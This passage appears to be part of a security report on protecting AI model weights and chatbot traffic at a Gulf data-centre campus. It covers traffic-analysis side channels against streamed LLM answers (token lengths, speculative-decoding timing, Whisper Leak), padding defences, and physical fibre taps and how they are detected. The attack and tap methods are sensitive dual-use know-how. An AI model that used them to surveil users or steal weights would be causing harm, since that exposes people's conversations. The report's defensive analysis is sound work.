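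Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), Hurst argued that the list might have looked the same without a new attack, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had both found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are keeping their methods secret.

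The recommended fix is to switch to post-quantum methods, which replace elliptic curves and RSA but not AES, so the problem almost certainly lies in the older key exchanges and signatures. It is not yet known whether it is limited to 256-bit curves. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, received a briefing and advised people in a post to assume that it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

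An eavesdropper who recorded an ordinary elliptic-curve session from a Gulf campus might not have to wait for a quantum computer to read it, only for the same discovery and enough computing power. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical and too expensive for most organisations. If so, splitting a checkpoint over a thousand sessions would help, because the attacker would have to break a thousand keys. However, some known attacks can reuse most of their work from one key to the next, and a state with its own large AI clusters would be better able than most to pay for the attack.

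#### How long the weights are worth reading

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and sixteen months later Meta let anyone download a model of broadly similar ability, Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model four months later. On this evidence, stolen weights lose most of their commercial value within about a year, or perhaps two for a checkpoint of an unreleased model.

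Nobody would pay frontier prices for an old stolen model, but it would keep some value. A thief could study it to find weaknesses that its successors share, or run it without safeguards for tasks it still does well enough.

If breaking the key exchange required a quantum computer, recording the encrypted weights would be of little use, because the model would probably be obsolete before such a machine was ready. But an attack that runs on ordinary computers could arrive while the model was still valuable, and official deadlines are too late to deal with that. Cloudflare Radar's page refers to a US executive order that sets a deadline of 2030, and Hurst notes that Britain wants the most important systems upgraded by the start of 2031. A tenant that upgraded its links just in time for either date could have exposed every model it sent in 2027 throughout that model's useful life.

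The companies involved seem to understand this. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Oracle, which operates Stargate UAE with OpenAI, joined seven technology companies in urging others to hurry too. The first buildings in Abu Dhabi are due to start running this month, so some traffic may leave the campus before OpenAI has finished migrating. OpenAI presumably counts transfers of weights as critical, but it has not published a list of critical systems.

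The new campus has an advantage because little of its traffic has been recorded. If its operators use post-quantum key exchange or preloaded keys from the first day, an eavesdropper will have nothing useful to store. The operators have less control over the encryption of prompts, which can stay sensitive for decades, because the user's device must also support post-quantum key exchange. About a quarter of connections from human users to Cloudflare still don't use it.

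## What traffic analysis reveals about encrypted links

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the size, timing and addresses of traffic without reading it, so an observer can often try it even when a tenant has encrypted everything. An observer at a Gulf campus could apply it to conversations between users and a model, a use that researchers have studied closely since 2024. The observer could also apply it to the bulk links between the campus and a developer's other sites, but there is much less evidence about those.

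### Guessing words from their length

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready, so that the user can start reading. TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so the length of each encrypted packet reveals the length of the token inside.

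Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives the example of a model that answered a question about Portugal by sending "Port" in a 95-byte packet and "ug" in a 93-byte one. Anyone who works out that the wrapping takes up 91 bytes knows that the answer begins with a four-letter token followed by a two-letter one.

A list of lengths could fit a vast number of sentences. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the possibilities by training a language model to turn lengths back into text. They gave it the surrounding sentences as context and trained it on the target chatbot's writing style. On answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, the system accurately reconstructed 29% and inferred the topic of 55%. Later summaries, such as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), give 27% and 53%.

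When Cloudflare tried the attack with other prompts and models, the accuracy varied enormously. Cloudflare also pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check the result. One reconstructed sentence may be nearly perfect, and the next may have only the conjunctions right.

### Guessing the subject from the model's speed

Many AI services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Accepted tokens arrive together. If the large model rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and continues from that point. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than text that is hard to predict.

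*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 showed no difference. On their own server, Carlini and Nasr tried to tell medical conversations from programming ones while using five methods of speeding up a model. After ten messages, they were right between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time. On the ChatGPT website, they were right about 80% of the time from a single answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

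These attacks can go out of date. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timing did no better than guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, while attacks on Claude worked throughout. An eavesdropper would have to keep collecting new examples, which requires only an ordinary user account.

Packet sizes can reveal the same pattern, because an accepted draft makes a bigger packet. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used this in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. With the model's randomness set low, they succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 40% when the attacker did not know the exact questions and practised on similar ones. The lower figures are the better guide to real surveillance,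 since people seldom choose from a list of 50 questions.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether conversations on one sensitive topic could be picked out from a mass of ordinary ones, which is closer to what an intelligence agency might want. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted piece of the answers and trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings, holding back 20 versions of the question for the final test.

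Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. On a score that combines the two, where 100% is perfect, the best classifier got above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. It scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Two of the Gemini models sent about 55 tokens at a time, which probably made their traffic harder to classify. But the classifier still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which also grouped their tokens, about four at a time.

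McDonald and Bar Or then projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, an eavesdropper could find at least 5% to 20% of those conversations with 100% precision for 17 models. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concluded that a government agency or internet provider could "reliably identify" users who asked about particular subjects. That conclusion depends on a false-alarm rate that the experiment was too small to measure.

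### One conversation in 10,000

Suppose an agency monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are about a forbidden topic. Its classifier catches half of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag 50 real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations on the topic, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

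precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When the topic is rare, almost everything depends on *f*:

| False alarms | Innocent conversations flagged | Real ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The Whisper Leak results don't show which row applies. Four of the models have a precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, the result that a single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary conversations would produce. The "100%" results therefore most likely mean that the classifier made no false alarms in a sample of that size. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce none in such a test about one time in ten. If it caught 20% of the target conversations, its real precision would be 2%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their figures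 are extrapolations, and Microsoft calls them projections limited by the amount of data.

An agency can make its classifier's flags more reliable by monitoring fewer people. If it monitors only a group of activists, one in ten of their conversations is on the topic, and it uses the classifier with one false alarm in 1,000, then 98% of the conversations it flags will be on the topic.

An observer can also wait for a second flag. Each flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a conversation is on the topic by 500 (a hit rate of one half divided by a false-positive rate of one in 1,000). Those odds start at about 1 to 10,000 and rise to 1 to 20 after one flag. If the classifier flags another of the user's conversations on the same subject the next day, they rise to 25 to 1. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since a student of banking law could set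 off the same false alarm every evening.

A carrier is well placed to do both because it knows which subscriber has which line and can monitor that line for months. The agency may not need high precision if a flag only has to justify a closer look at someone. In Saudi Arabia, where courts have imposed long prison sentences for social media posts, a wrong flag could do serious harm.

### The defences and how well they work

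Cloudflare responded to the first attack in 2024 by adding a field of random length to every piece of a streamed answer. After Whisper Leak, OpenAI and xAI added protection in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure cloud in October. OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft also used random padding. McDonald and Bar Or report, without naming them, that some other providers declined to act and several never replied.

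They tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini, which stayed more vulnerable than most models:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little bandwidth |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The text appears in small jumps |
| Adding decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

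Even these small improvements can matter when the topic is rare, because a slightly less accurate classifier can raise many more false alarms. Microsoft says its padding reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. That may well be true of mass screening, although McDonald and Bar Or do not give the precision at 10,000 to one for padded traffic. The claim is less convincing for an agency watching 50 known people.

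Customers can also turn off the protection. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, padding is on by default, but a customer that trusts the network between its application and OpenAI can disable it to save bandwidth. A company in Dubai with a private line from e& might think its network meets that condition.

The weakest point is often an application that another organisation builds on top of the model. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A hospital's chatbot, for example, may receive padded text from the model provider but stream it to patients one token at a time without padding. In a test on such a chatbot, built on a GPT model, a classifier sorted medical conversations into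 ten topics with 92% accuracy. The researchers also reconstructed whole conversations and estimated that they recovered about 70% of the information on average.

If the UAE connects government agencies to the models at Stargate UAE as planned, OpenAI could pad all the traffic that leaves its machines, but each ministry's web developers would determine how much an observer could learn from the public's connections to the ministry's site.

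In another test, from September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 sessions with ten small open models (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). They identified the model from the encrypted traffic with about 98% accuracy. Using only the encrypted traffic that carried the answers, they identified which of six types of request the user had made, such as programming or summarising, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

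The researchers also studied teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. Using all of a team's traffic to the model, they could identify which of ten kinds of task it was doing with about 85% accuracy. Using only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 67% to 78%. Agents may be easier to recognise than people because a long job leaves a long pattern of requests and pauses. But the classifiers only had to choose from a fixed list, and the researchers recorded the traffic on their own equipment, with little of the noise of a real network.

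According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there was no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because an eavesdropper who just records packet sizes leaves nothing for the victim to find.

### Where the observer has to be

In most of these experiments, the observer could separate one conversation from the next. A carrier can do this on a user's home connection, and often on a campus's ordinary internet link. Separating conversations would be much harder on a line that mixes thousands of them inside one encrypted tunnel.

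The new campus changes little for someone in Dubai, because the local carrier already sees the pattern of their chats whether the model runs in Abu Dhabi or Virginia. For someone in Mumbai, a conversation that used to avoid the Gulf may now pass through an Emirati carrier's routers. The AI company could prevent most of this exposure by ending users' sessions at a server in India and sending their combined traffic to Abu Dhabi through an IPsec tunnel. The Indian carrier would still see each user's pattern. It is not publicly known how OpenAI will route this traffic.

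### What the bulk links could show

No published experiment seems to have tested traffic analysis on links between AI data centres. The clues in this table are therefore inferences from typical file sizes and normal practice:

| What the observer sees | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One incoming burst of a terabyte or two | A new model has arrived | A batch of training data |
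| Outgoing bursts of equal size every few hours | A training run is sending checkpoints to another site | Routine backups |
| Regular pulses in both directions | Two sites are training one model together | Storage systems copying each other |
| Outgoing traffic that rises by day and falls at night | Users are asking questions, and the hours suggest their time zones | Office staff using other services |
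| Equal bursts to several campuses on one day | A developer is deploying the same model at each | A large software update |

The size of an encrypted transfer can help an observer narrow down what it contains. In a common training setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy and eight for the running averages that guide the training. A model with a trillion weights would therefore produce 14-terabyte checkpoints, each filling a 400-gigabit link for nearly five minutes. A single burst of that size could have many explanations, but forty of them, six hours apart, would look very much like a training run, and an observer could estimate the model's size. When the series stopped, the run would probably have finished or failed.

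Developers normally save most checkpoints to storage inside the campus, where the carrier cannot see them. Only copies sent elsewhere would appear on the link, so an observer could miss a whole training run. Compression and changes in number format would also distort any estimate of the model's size.

The number of users is easier to estimate. Carlini and Nasr noticed that Claude 3 sent about 150 bytes of other data with each token. If a model streams 50 tokens per second to each user, a million simultaneous answers would use about 60 gigabits per second. A carrier that measured 30 gigabits per second could guess that half a million users were receiving answers, though images and video would distort the figure.

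The partner sites are the hardest thing to hide, because the carrier knows where its leased lines end and can see the addresses of a tunnel's gateways. A new link between Abu Dhabi and an unfamiliar data centre could reveal a partnership before anyone announced it.

The closest research looks at physical signals from computers rather than network traffic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes detectors that use these signals to try to distinguish AI training from other work. The recordings covered 17 AI models and included attempts to disguise training, for example by slowing it down or mixing it with other work. In the configurations studied, training kept a distinct signature at each weight update. Recognising training in a whole data centre is harder because many jobs run at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models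 this problem as one large training run on top of many smaller ones, all behind the same electricity meter. A shared network link would mix traffic from different jobs in much the same way.

Power use is another source of information for the host state. G42's subsidiary runs the buildings at Stargate UAE and can presumably measure how much electricity each hall uses. Hiding traffic patterns would therefore conceal relatively little from the UAE. It would be more useful against a foreign agency with access to the cable but not the campus.

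### Keeping the link full

The simplest way to hide a traffic pattern is to send data at a constant rate. When there is no real data to send, the equipment sends encrypted filler, which an observer cannot distinguish from real data.

A tenant can do this at three layers:

- **IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS)**, a 2023 extension of IPsec, sends packets of equal size at a steady rate between two gateways. It combines small packets, splits large ones and fills any remaining space with padding.
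- **Ethernet privacy frames**, a 2023 addition to MACsec, do much the same on a single link. They also hide the hardware addresses of the frames inside. A tenant could use them on managed fibre, where the carrier runs the optical equipment, if its routers support them.
- **Optical-layer encryption** already has this effect, as long as the tenant runs the optical terminals.

A 400-gigabit link that is always full carries about 130 petabytes in each direction in a 30-day month. The cost depends almost entirely on how the tenant pays for the link.

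Rent on dark fibre, managed fibre or a leased wavelength is normally the same whether the line is busy or idle. Filler traffic makes the routers and encryption chips use slightly more electricity. An extra 500 watts, for example, would cost about $440 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The tenant also needs routers that can encrypt at full speed, but it would want those for its real transfers anyway.

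Internet transit is different because the customer usually pays for the traffic. Carriers often bill for the rate that a customer exceeds only 5% of the time, so the customer can send short bursts totaling up to 36 hours a month at no extra cost. A company that moves a few checkpoints a week benefits from this rule, but it loses that benefit if it keeps its link constantly full. At an assumed price of 50 cents per month for each megabit per second, a full 400-gigabit connection would cost $200,000 a month. If real traffic needed only a tenth of that capacity, $180,000 of the bill would pay for filler.

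Charging by volume is even worse. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, 130 petabytes would cost $6.5 million a month in one direction. Large customers negotiate lower prices, but only an extraordinary discount would make this competitive with a leased line.

A tenant that has to use transit can choose a lower steady rate. A constant 20 gigabits per second would cost a twentieth as much and still move a five-terabyte checkpoint in 33 minutes. The tenant could also send five terabytes at the same time every night, whether or not it has anything new to send. An observer could then see that the sites exchanged data, but not which transfers contained anything new.

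More elaborate schemes that try to save bandwidth have a mixed record. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) reviews methods for hiding which website someone is visiting. BuFLO, which sends at a constant rate, more than doubled the traffic. WTF-PAD, which fills only suspicious gaps, added less than 60%, but researchers later broke it with a better classifier. There is little reason to take that risk on a dedicated link, because the bandwidth is already paid for.

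A fixed-rate tunnel cannot protect a conversation all the way to the user's phone, so the AI service has to pad its answers instead. Wei and colleagues found that making all packets the same size cut their attack's accuracy by 98% but multiplied the data in each packet by 230. The padded packets are still small. If a token is four or five letters long, each packet holds about a kilobyte, and an answer at 50 tokens per second uses 0.4 megabits per second, less than a typical video call. A million answers at once would need about 400 gigabits per second. At the same assumed transit price, that would cost $200,000 a month, which a company with that many users could afford. According to Zhang and colleagues, changing the standard message format can break existing applications, which is often a bigger obstacle than the cost of the change.

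### How much harm the patterns can do

The most serious harm is to users, because a correct guess about a conversation's topic may be all an agency wants. It can learn that a civil servant has been asking about asylum without seeing the exact words. The people most at risk are those who use small applications that stream without padding, on lines where the carrier knows their names.

For AI companies, traffic patterns mainly expose plans. A rival government could learn that a new model had reached Abu Dhabi, estimate how many people used it, or notice that a training run had stopped early. This information could be valuable for a few weeks before an announcement but would matter little afterwards. A developer that leases its own fibre can hide most of it at almost no cost, so it has little excuse for leaving it visible.

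Traffic analysis cannot recover a model's weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each contain eight trillion bits, and no classifier can reconstruct them from the few numbers that describe an encrypted transfer's size and timing. A thief could still use traffic analysis to choose which two minutes of encrypted traffic to record in the hope of decrypting them later, or to estimate when a readable copy of a new model was on the servers in Abu Dhabi.

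## Physical taps on fibre and at landing stations

Anyone who wants to record a campus's traffic must first copy the light in the fibre that carries it. The carrier can do this with its own equipment, but an outsider has to reach the fibre and fit an optical tap, which diverts a small share of the light to a second receiver. If the tenant has encrypted the traffic, the tap yields only ciphertext, so taps matter most on unencrypted links, some of which may be inside the campus.

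### How a tap copies light

The simplest tap is a splitter, a small glass component with one fibre going in and two coming out. It needs no electricity and cannot filter traffic, so both outputs carry everything on the fibre. A technician can fit one at a connection panel, where short plug-in cables join fibres. The line goes down for a few seconds while the cable is unplugged.

An intruder can also tap a fibre by bending it. Light normally stays in a fibre because it meets the edge of the glass core at a shallow angle and reflects back inside. In a tight curve, some of it meets the edge too steeply and escapes through the side, where a detector can collect it. *Multichannel Hybrid Quantum Cryptography for Submarine Optical Communications* (2025) gives the usual bending radius for a tap as 5 to 10 millimetres, while the equipment maker Tellabs tells installers to keep the radius to at least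 37.5 millimetres. Bending does not interrupt the line, but the intruder has to open the cable and find the right strand, and a land cable may hold hundreds.

A panel in a carrier's building is far easier to tap than a cable on the seabed. The plugs are within reach and usually labelled, there is power for a recorder, and spare fibres can carry the copy elsewhere. An undersea cable may lie under kilometres of water, and it carries thousands of volts for its amplifiers. In the 1970s, American divers recorded a Soviet telephone cable by placing a device around it to pick up the magnetic field from its copper wires. That method doesn't work on fibre, because the light inside gives off no magnetic field that such a device could detect. A spy who tapped a fibre on the seabed would also have to store the data there or send it home.

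A cable landing station is on dry land and handles all of the undersea cable's traffic. But the network engineer Brian Reid explained in *Declaration of Dr. Brian Reid* (2018) that a tap there is much more complex than one where the carrier has already separated the colours of light. One fibre pair on the planned FIG cable could carry about 75 channels of 400 gigabits per second each, and a spy would need a receiver for each channel of interest.

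In a campus's meet-me room, a single short cable may carry one tenant's signal between the tenant's router and the carrier's terminal. *Meet Me Room Policy, Rules, and Regulations* (2025), from the data-centre operator STACK, classifies such a room as a high-security area.

### What a 1% tap costs the line

Engineers measure changes in the brightness of light in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. If a tap diverts a fraction *t* of the light:

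loss on the line = −10 log₁₀(1 − *t*)

weakness of the tapped signal = −10 log₁₀(*t*)

| Share of light diverted | Loss on the line | Tapped signal, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 dB | 30 dB weaker |
| 1% | 0.04 dB | 20 dB weaker |
| 10% | 0.46 dB | 10 dB weaker |
| 50% | 3 dB | 3 dB weaker |

A 1% tap adds about 0.04 dB of loss, as much as an extra 200 metres of modern fibre, which loses about 0.2 dB per kilometre. *Bichromatic Quantum Teleportation of Weak Coherent Polarization States on a Metropolitan Fiber* (2026) reports a total loss of 12 dB on a 30-kilometre line in Berlin, including its connectors and panels, which is about 275 times the loss from the tap. Temperature changes, an ageing laser or dust on a connector can easily shift the brightness by more than 0.04 dB.

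However, a real tap usually loses more light than this calculation assumes. A splitter at a panel usually adds at least one connector, which may lose 0.2 to 0.5 dB, and a bend in the fibre usually leaks more light than the detector catches. These extra losses may be easier to notice than the loss of the light the intruder collects.

The intruder must also be able to read the weaker copy. An optical amplifier can restore its power but adds noise. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is roughly 58 + *P* − *F*, where *P* is the power of the tapped signal in decibels relative to one milliwatt and *F* is the amplifier's noise figure in decibels. Near a transmitter that sends one milliwatt per channel, a 1% tap gives *P* = −20. With a typical *F* of 5, the ratio is 33 dB, which exceeds the roughly 20 to 25 dB that a 400-gigabit signal needs.

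After 80 kilometres of fibre, the same tap would give only 17 dB, so the intruder would have to take more light and risk discovery. Small taps therefore work best near transmitters and amplifiers, which is another reason to guard the carrier's buildings more closely than the ducts between them.

### The taps that became public

The best-documented tap was in a San Francisco building where the American carrier AT&T exchanged traffic with other networks. In January 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, went to the offices of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and said he could prove that the NSA was tapping the internet (Boing Boing, *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying*, 2026).

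Klein's evidence included internal AT&T documents. AT&T had cut the fibres that connected it to 14 other networks and two internet exchanges, and inserted splitters. These let half of the light continue and sent the other half to Room 641A, which only employees with NSA clearance could enter. The documents list a computer that could analyse the content of traffic in real time, and they mention similar installations in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the US telecom regulator, estimated that there were 15 to 20 such sites, according to EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*.

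This evidence is unusually strong because it does not depend on leaked intelligence files. Klein had connected circuits to the splitter cabinet himself, and an AT&T director testified that the documents were authentic. The documents do not establish what the NSA kept. Reid, an expert witness for people who sued the agency, concluded that the equipment copied everything on those fibres and that another device then selected what to keep. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

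The splitters in San Francisco weakened the signal on each line by about 3 dB, roughly 70 times the loss from a 1% tap. AT&T had a written procedure for installing them, so they did not need to be hidden from its own monitoring. If e& or stc tapped a customer's line, it would not need to hide the tap from its own monitoring either.

#### Oman and Cornwall

Another reported site is much closer to the campuses. The Register's *Revealed* (2014) described a secret British centre at Seeb, on Oman's northern coast, with direct access to nine undersea cables. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, copied all their traffic into huge temporary stores and searched it for items of interest. The station began as a satellite listening post that Britain built with the Omani government.

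The account of cable tapping at Seeb rests on leaked GCHQ documents, from a set of 58,000 that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden downloaded in 2012. The Guardian had reported on the wider British programme, Tempora, a year before that account was published but left out the Middle Eastern location, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *GCHQ Intercept Sites in Oman*. Britain has since acknowledged intercepting cable traffic in bulk, but it is not known to have confirmed the Omani site, and whether the site still operates is unclear.

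Several of the new routes out of the Gulf pass through Oman. The Oman Emirates Gateway, for example, leads to a data centre at Barka, about 30 kilometres along the coast from Seeb. Duncan Campbell, who wrote the Register's report, told Middle East Eye (2021) that the stretch from Port Said in Egypt to Oman was one of the greatest areas for telecom traffic "and therefore surveillance". A tenant that chooses an Omani route to avoid a war zone might send its traffic past a British tap.

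The Register also reported that GCHQ had tapped two cables of the FLAG system, which comes ashore in Cornwall, without telling the owners. GCHQ reportedly placed the taps at an undisclosed site in Britain and sent the copied traffic to its base at Bude over separate links. Paganini's *British firm now owned by Vodafone aided GCHQ in wiretapping undersea cables* (2014) describes other leaked documents about a telecom company that did cooperate. If an AI company had a private fibre pair into Kalba, its traffic could be tapped after coming ashore, with or without a telecom company's cooperation.

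#### The links between Google's data centres

The closest precedent for a tap on an AI company's private links is MUSCULAR, a British and American programme that copied traffic between Google's data centres. The Washington Post's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* reported that the programme copied entire flows of data and also covered Yahoo. British staff ran the interception site and let the NSA contribute 100,000 search terms.

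A leaked document dated 9 January 2013 gave the number of records collected as around 181 million, according to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013). The records included the content of messages and information about who had sent them. This account is based on Snowden's documents and the Post's interviews with officials. The agencies' interception points are still secret, so it is unknown whether they used splitters or had a carrier's help.

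Google's chief lawyer said the company was "outraged" that the US government had intercepted data from its private fibre (Democracy Now!, *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links*, 2013). Google has since encrypted the links, so the same tap would now record only ciphertext, even if undetected.

### Finding a tap

Network engineers already have instruments that can reveal some taps. UTOPIA Fiber (2025), an American network, requires contractors to test splices with a reflectometer and measure the total loss on each line with a power meter.

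A reflectometer sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the faint reflections that come back. It plots their brightness against distance, and each connector or splice appears as a step, as on the Berlin line. A step that was absent from an earlier measurement could be a tap. However, 0.04 dB is close to the smallest step a field instrument can measure reliably, and the strong reflection from an existing connector can hide a tap beside it.

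Power monitoring continuously measures the optical power at the receiver. It easily detects a 3 dB loss, or the short outage while someone fits a splitter, although an intruder could wait for planned maintenance. It is poor at detecting a tap that diverts 1% of the light. Carriers often set their amplifiers to keep the output constant, in which case the next amplifier makes up for the diverted light and the power at the receiver does not change.

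More sensitive detection methods need time. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, analysed one that checks each stretch of fibre by making two beams interact through sound waves in the glass. For weak taps, the number of measurements needed rises with 1/*t*², where *t* is the fraction of light tapped, so a tap that takes a tenth as much light needs a hundred times as long to detect. If a monitor needed one minute to detect a 10% tap, it would need 100 minutes for a 1% tap and about a week for a 0.1% tap. A five-terabyte checkpoint crosses a 400-gigabit-per-second link in 100 seconds, so an intruder with a 1% tap could copy it long before the monitor detected the tap.

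Vibration sensing detects physical disturbances near a cable rather than a loss of light. Digging, footsteps or a moving manhole cover slightly stretch a buried fibre, which changes the light that scatters back to the monitor. The equipment can locate a disturbance to within several metres on a line tens of kilometres long. It also picks up roadworks and passing lorries, and it cannot distinguish someone entering a manhole to tap the fibre from a repair crew.

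#### Polarisation tests in Dublin

Handling a fibre also changes the polarisation of the light inside it, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Modern long-distance receivers already measure polarisation, so monitoring it for taps may require only new software. Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues tested this on two lines in Dublin, a 21-kilometre dark fibre and a 63-kilometre ring in a working network (*Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring*, 2026). They recorded the polarisation on each line while it was undisturbed, while they gently bent the fibre and while they simulated a tap, then trained software to identify the condition from a quarter-second recording.

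When trained and tested on the same line, the new model was right 85% of the time on the dark fibre and 98% on the ring. An ordinary classifier trained on one line and tested on the other was right only 12% or 23% of the time, worse than guessing. The new model raised those figures to 95% and 74%, but part of it had already been trained on recordings from both lines, apparently with the correct labels. A company that wanted similar results on its own line would probably have to stage mock taps there first.

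False alarms would also be a problem. In the harder of the two cross-line tests, the model mistook 52% of gentle bends for taps. In the easier one, it correctly recognised 97.6% of the undisturbed recordings, but at four recordings a second, it would make about 8,300 mistakes on a day when nothing disturbed the line. An operator could reduce false alarms by responding only after many alarms in a row.

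The researchers also disturbed the ring intermittently by hand and removed the quiet intervals from the data. Their results are therefore better evidence that software can recognise someone handling a fibre than that it can find a tap left untouched for a year.

Polarisation drifts even when nobody touches the fibre. *Polarization Tracking and Active Compensation Using Classical Headers in Quantum Wrapper Networking* (2026) tracked polarisation on a 47.8-kilometre loop between Chicago and Evanston for about 60 hours and found changes over tens of seconds to minutes. A monitor can filter out such slow drift, but the filter might also hide an intruder who tightened a bend in the fibre gradually enough.

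#### When the carrier runs the monitor

On a leased wavelength or managed fibre, the carrier operates the monitoring equipment and receives the alarms. e&'s monitoring of its managed fibre should help to catch a foreign intruder, but it does not protect the tenant against a tap that e& has installed, because e& can ignore the alarm.

A tenant with dark fibre can run its own monitor, but it may be able to check only part of the line. Most amplifiers let light through in one direction only, so a reflectometer in Abu Dhabi could not examine the fibre beyond the first amplifier. To check the whole route to Kalba, the tenant would need instruments in the carrier's huts. The tenant also needs a baseline measurement of the untapped fibre to compare with later ones. If the carrier handed over the fibre with a tap already in place, the tenant would record the tap's loss as normal.

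### Why a tap inside the campus is worse

Encrypting traffic at the edge of a site does not protect against a tap inside the site, where the links between processors can carry the model itself.

Processors in the same server or rack exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. Links between servers usually use InfiniBand or a form of Ethernet called RoCE, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). InfiniBand and RoCE both use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its main processor. RDMA is very fast, but *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that it has no built-in encryption.

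When a cluster is answering questions, the weights mostly stay in the processors' memory, and the links carry intermediate results. The weights cross the network when servers load a model from shared storage. In one common training method, they also cross it at every step, because each processor stores only a slice of the model and has to fetch the rest.

A thief who tapped one fibre would seldom get the whole model, because large training runs usually divide the model so that each link carries only part of it, and fast links often spread one signal over several parallel fibres. But the fibres are short, with plugs at both ends, and the thief could put a recorder in the same room.

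People who already work in the building are best placed to fit such a tap. At Stargate UAE, G42's technicians and contractors presumably have to maintain the power and cooling near the processors. The partners have not published who may enter the halls alone or who checks the cables afterwards.

### Encryption between processors in 2026

Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors, the main generation before those chosen for Abu Dhabi, could not encrypt NVLink traffic when several worked together in protected mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) attributes this to the loss of performance encryption would cause, and warns that someone who intercepted the links might be able to read or alter the data.

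The next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated encryption hardware. Nvidia says its B200 and B300 servers can encrypt NVLink traffic across up to eight processors. This encryption is part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect data from whoever runs the machine and let a remote customer verify which software is running.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much the protection slows computing. They ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 processors. With well-configured software, answering questions was about 1% to 3% slower, but poor settings made it 30% to 40% slower. Training was 11% to 13% slower in two tests and 24% slower in another that used a more compact number format. They did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

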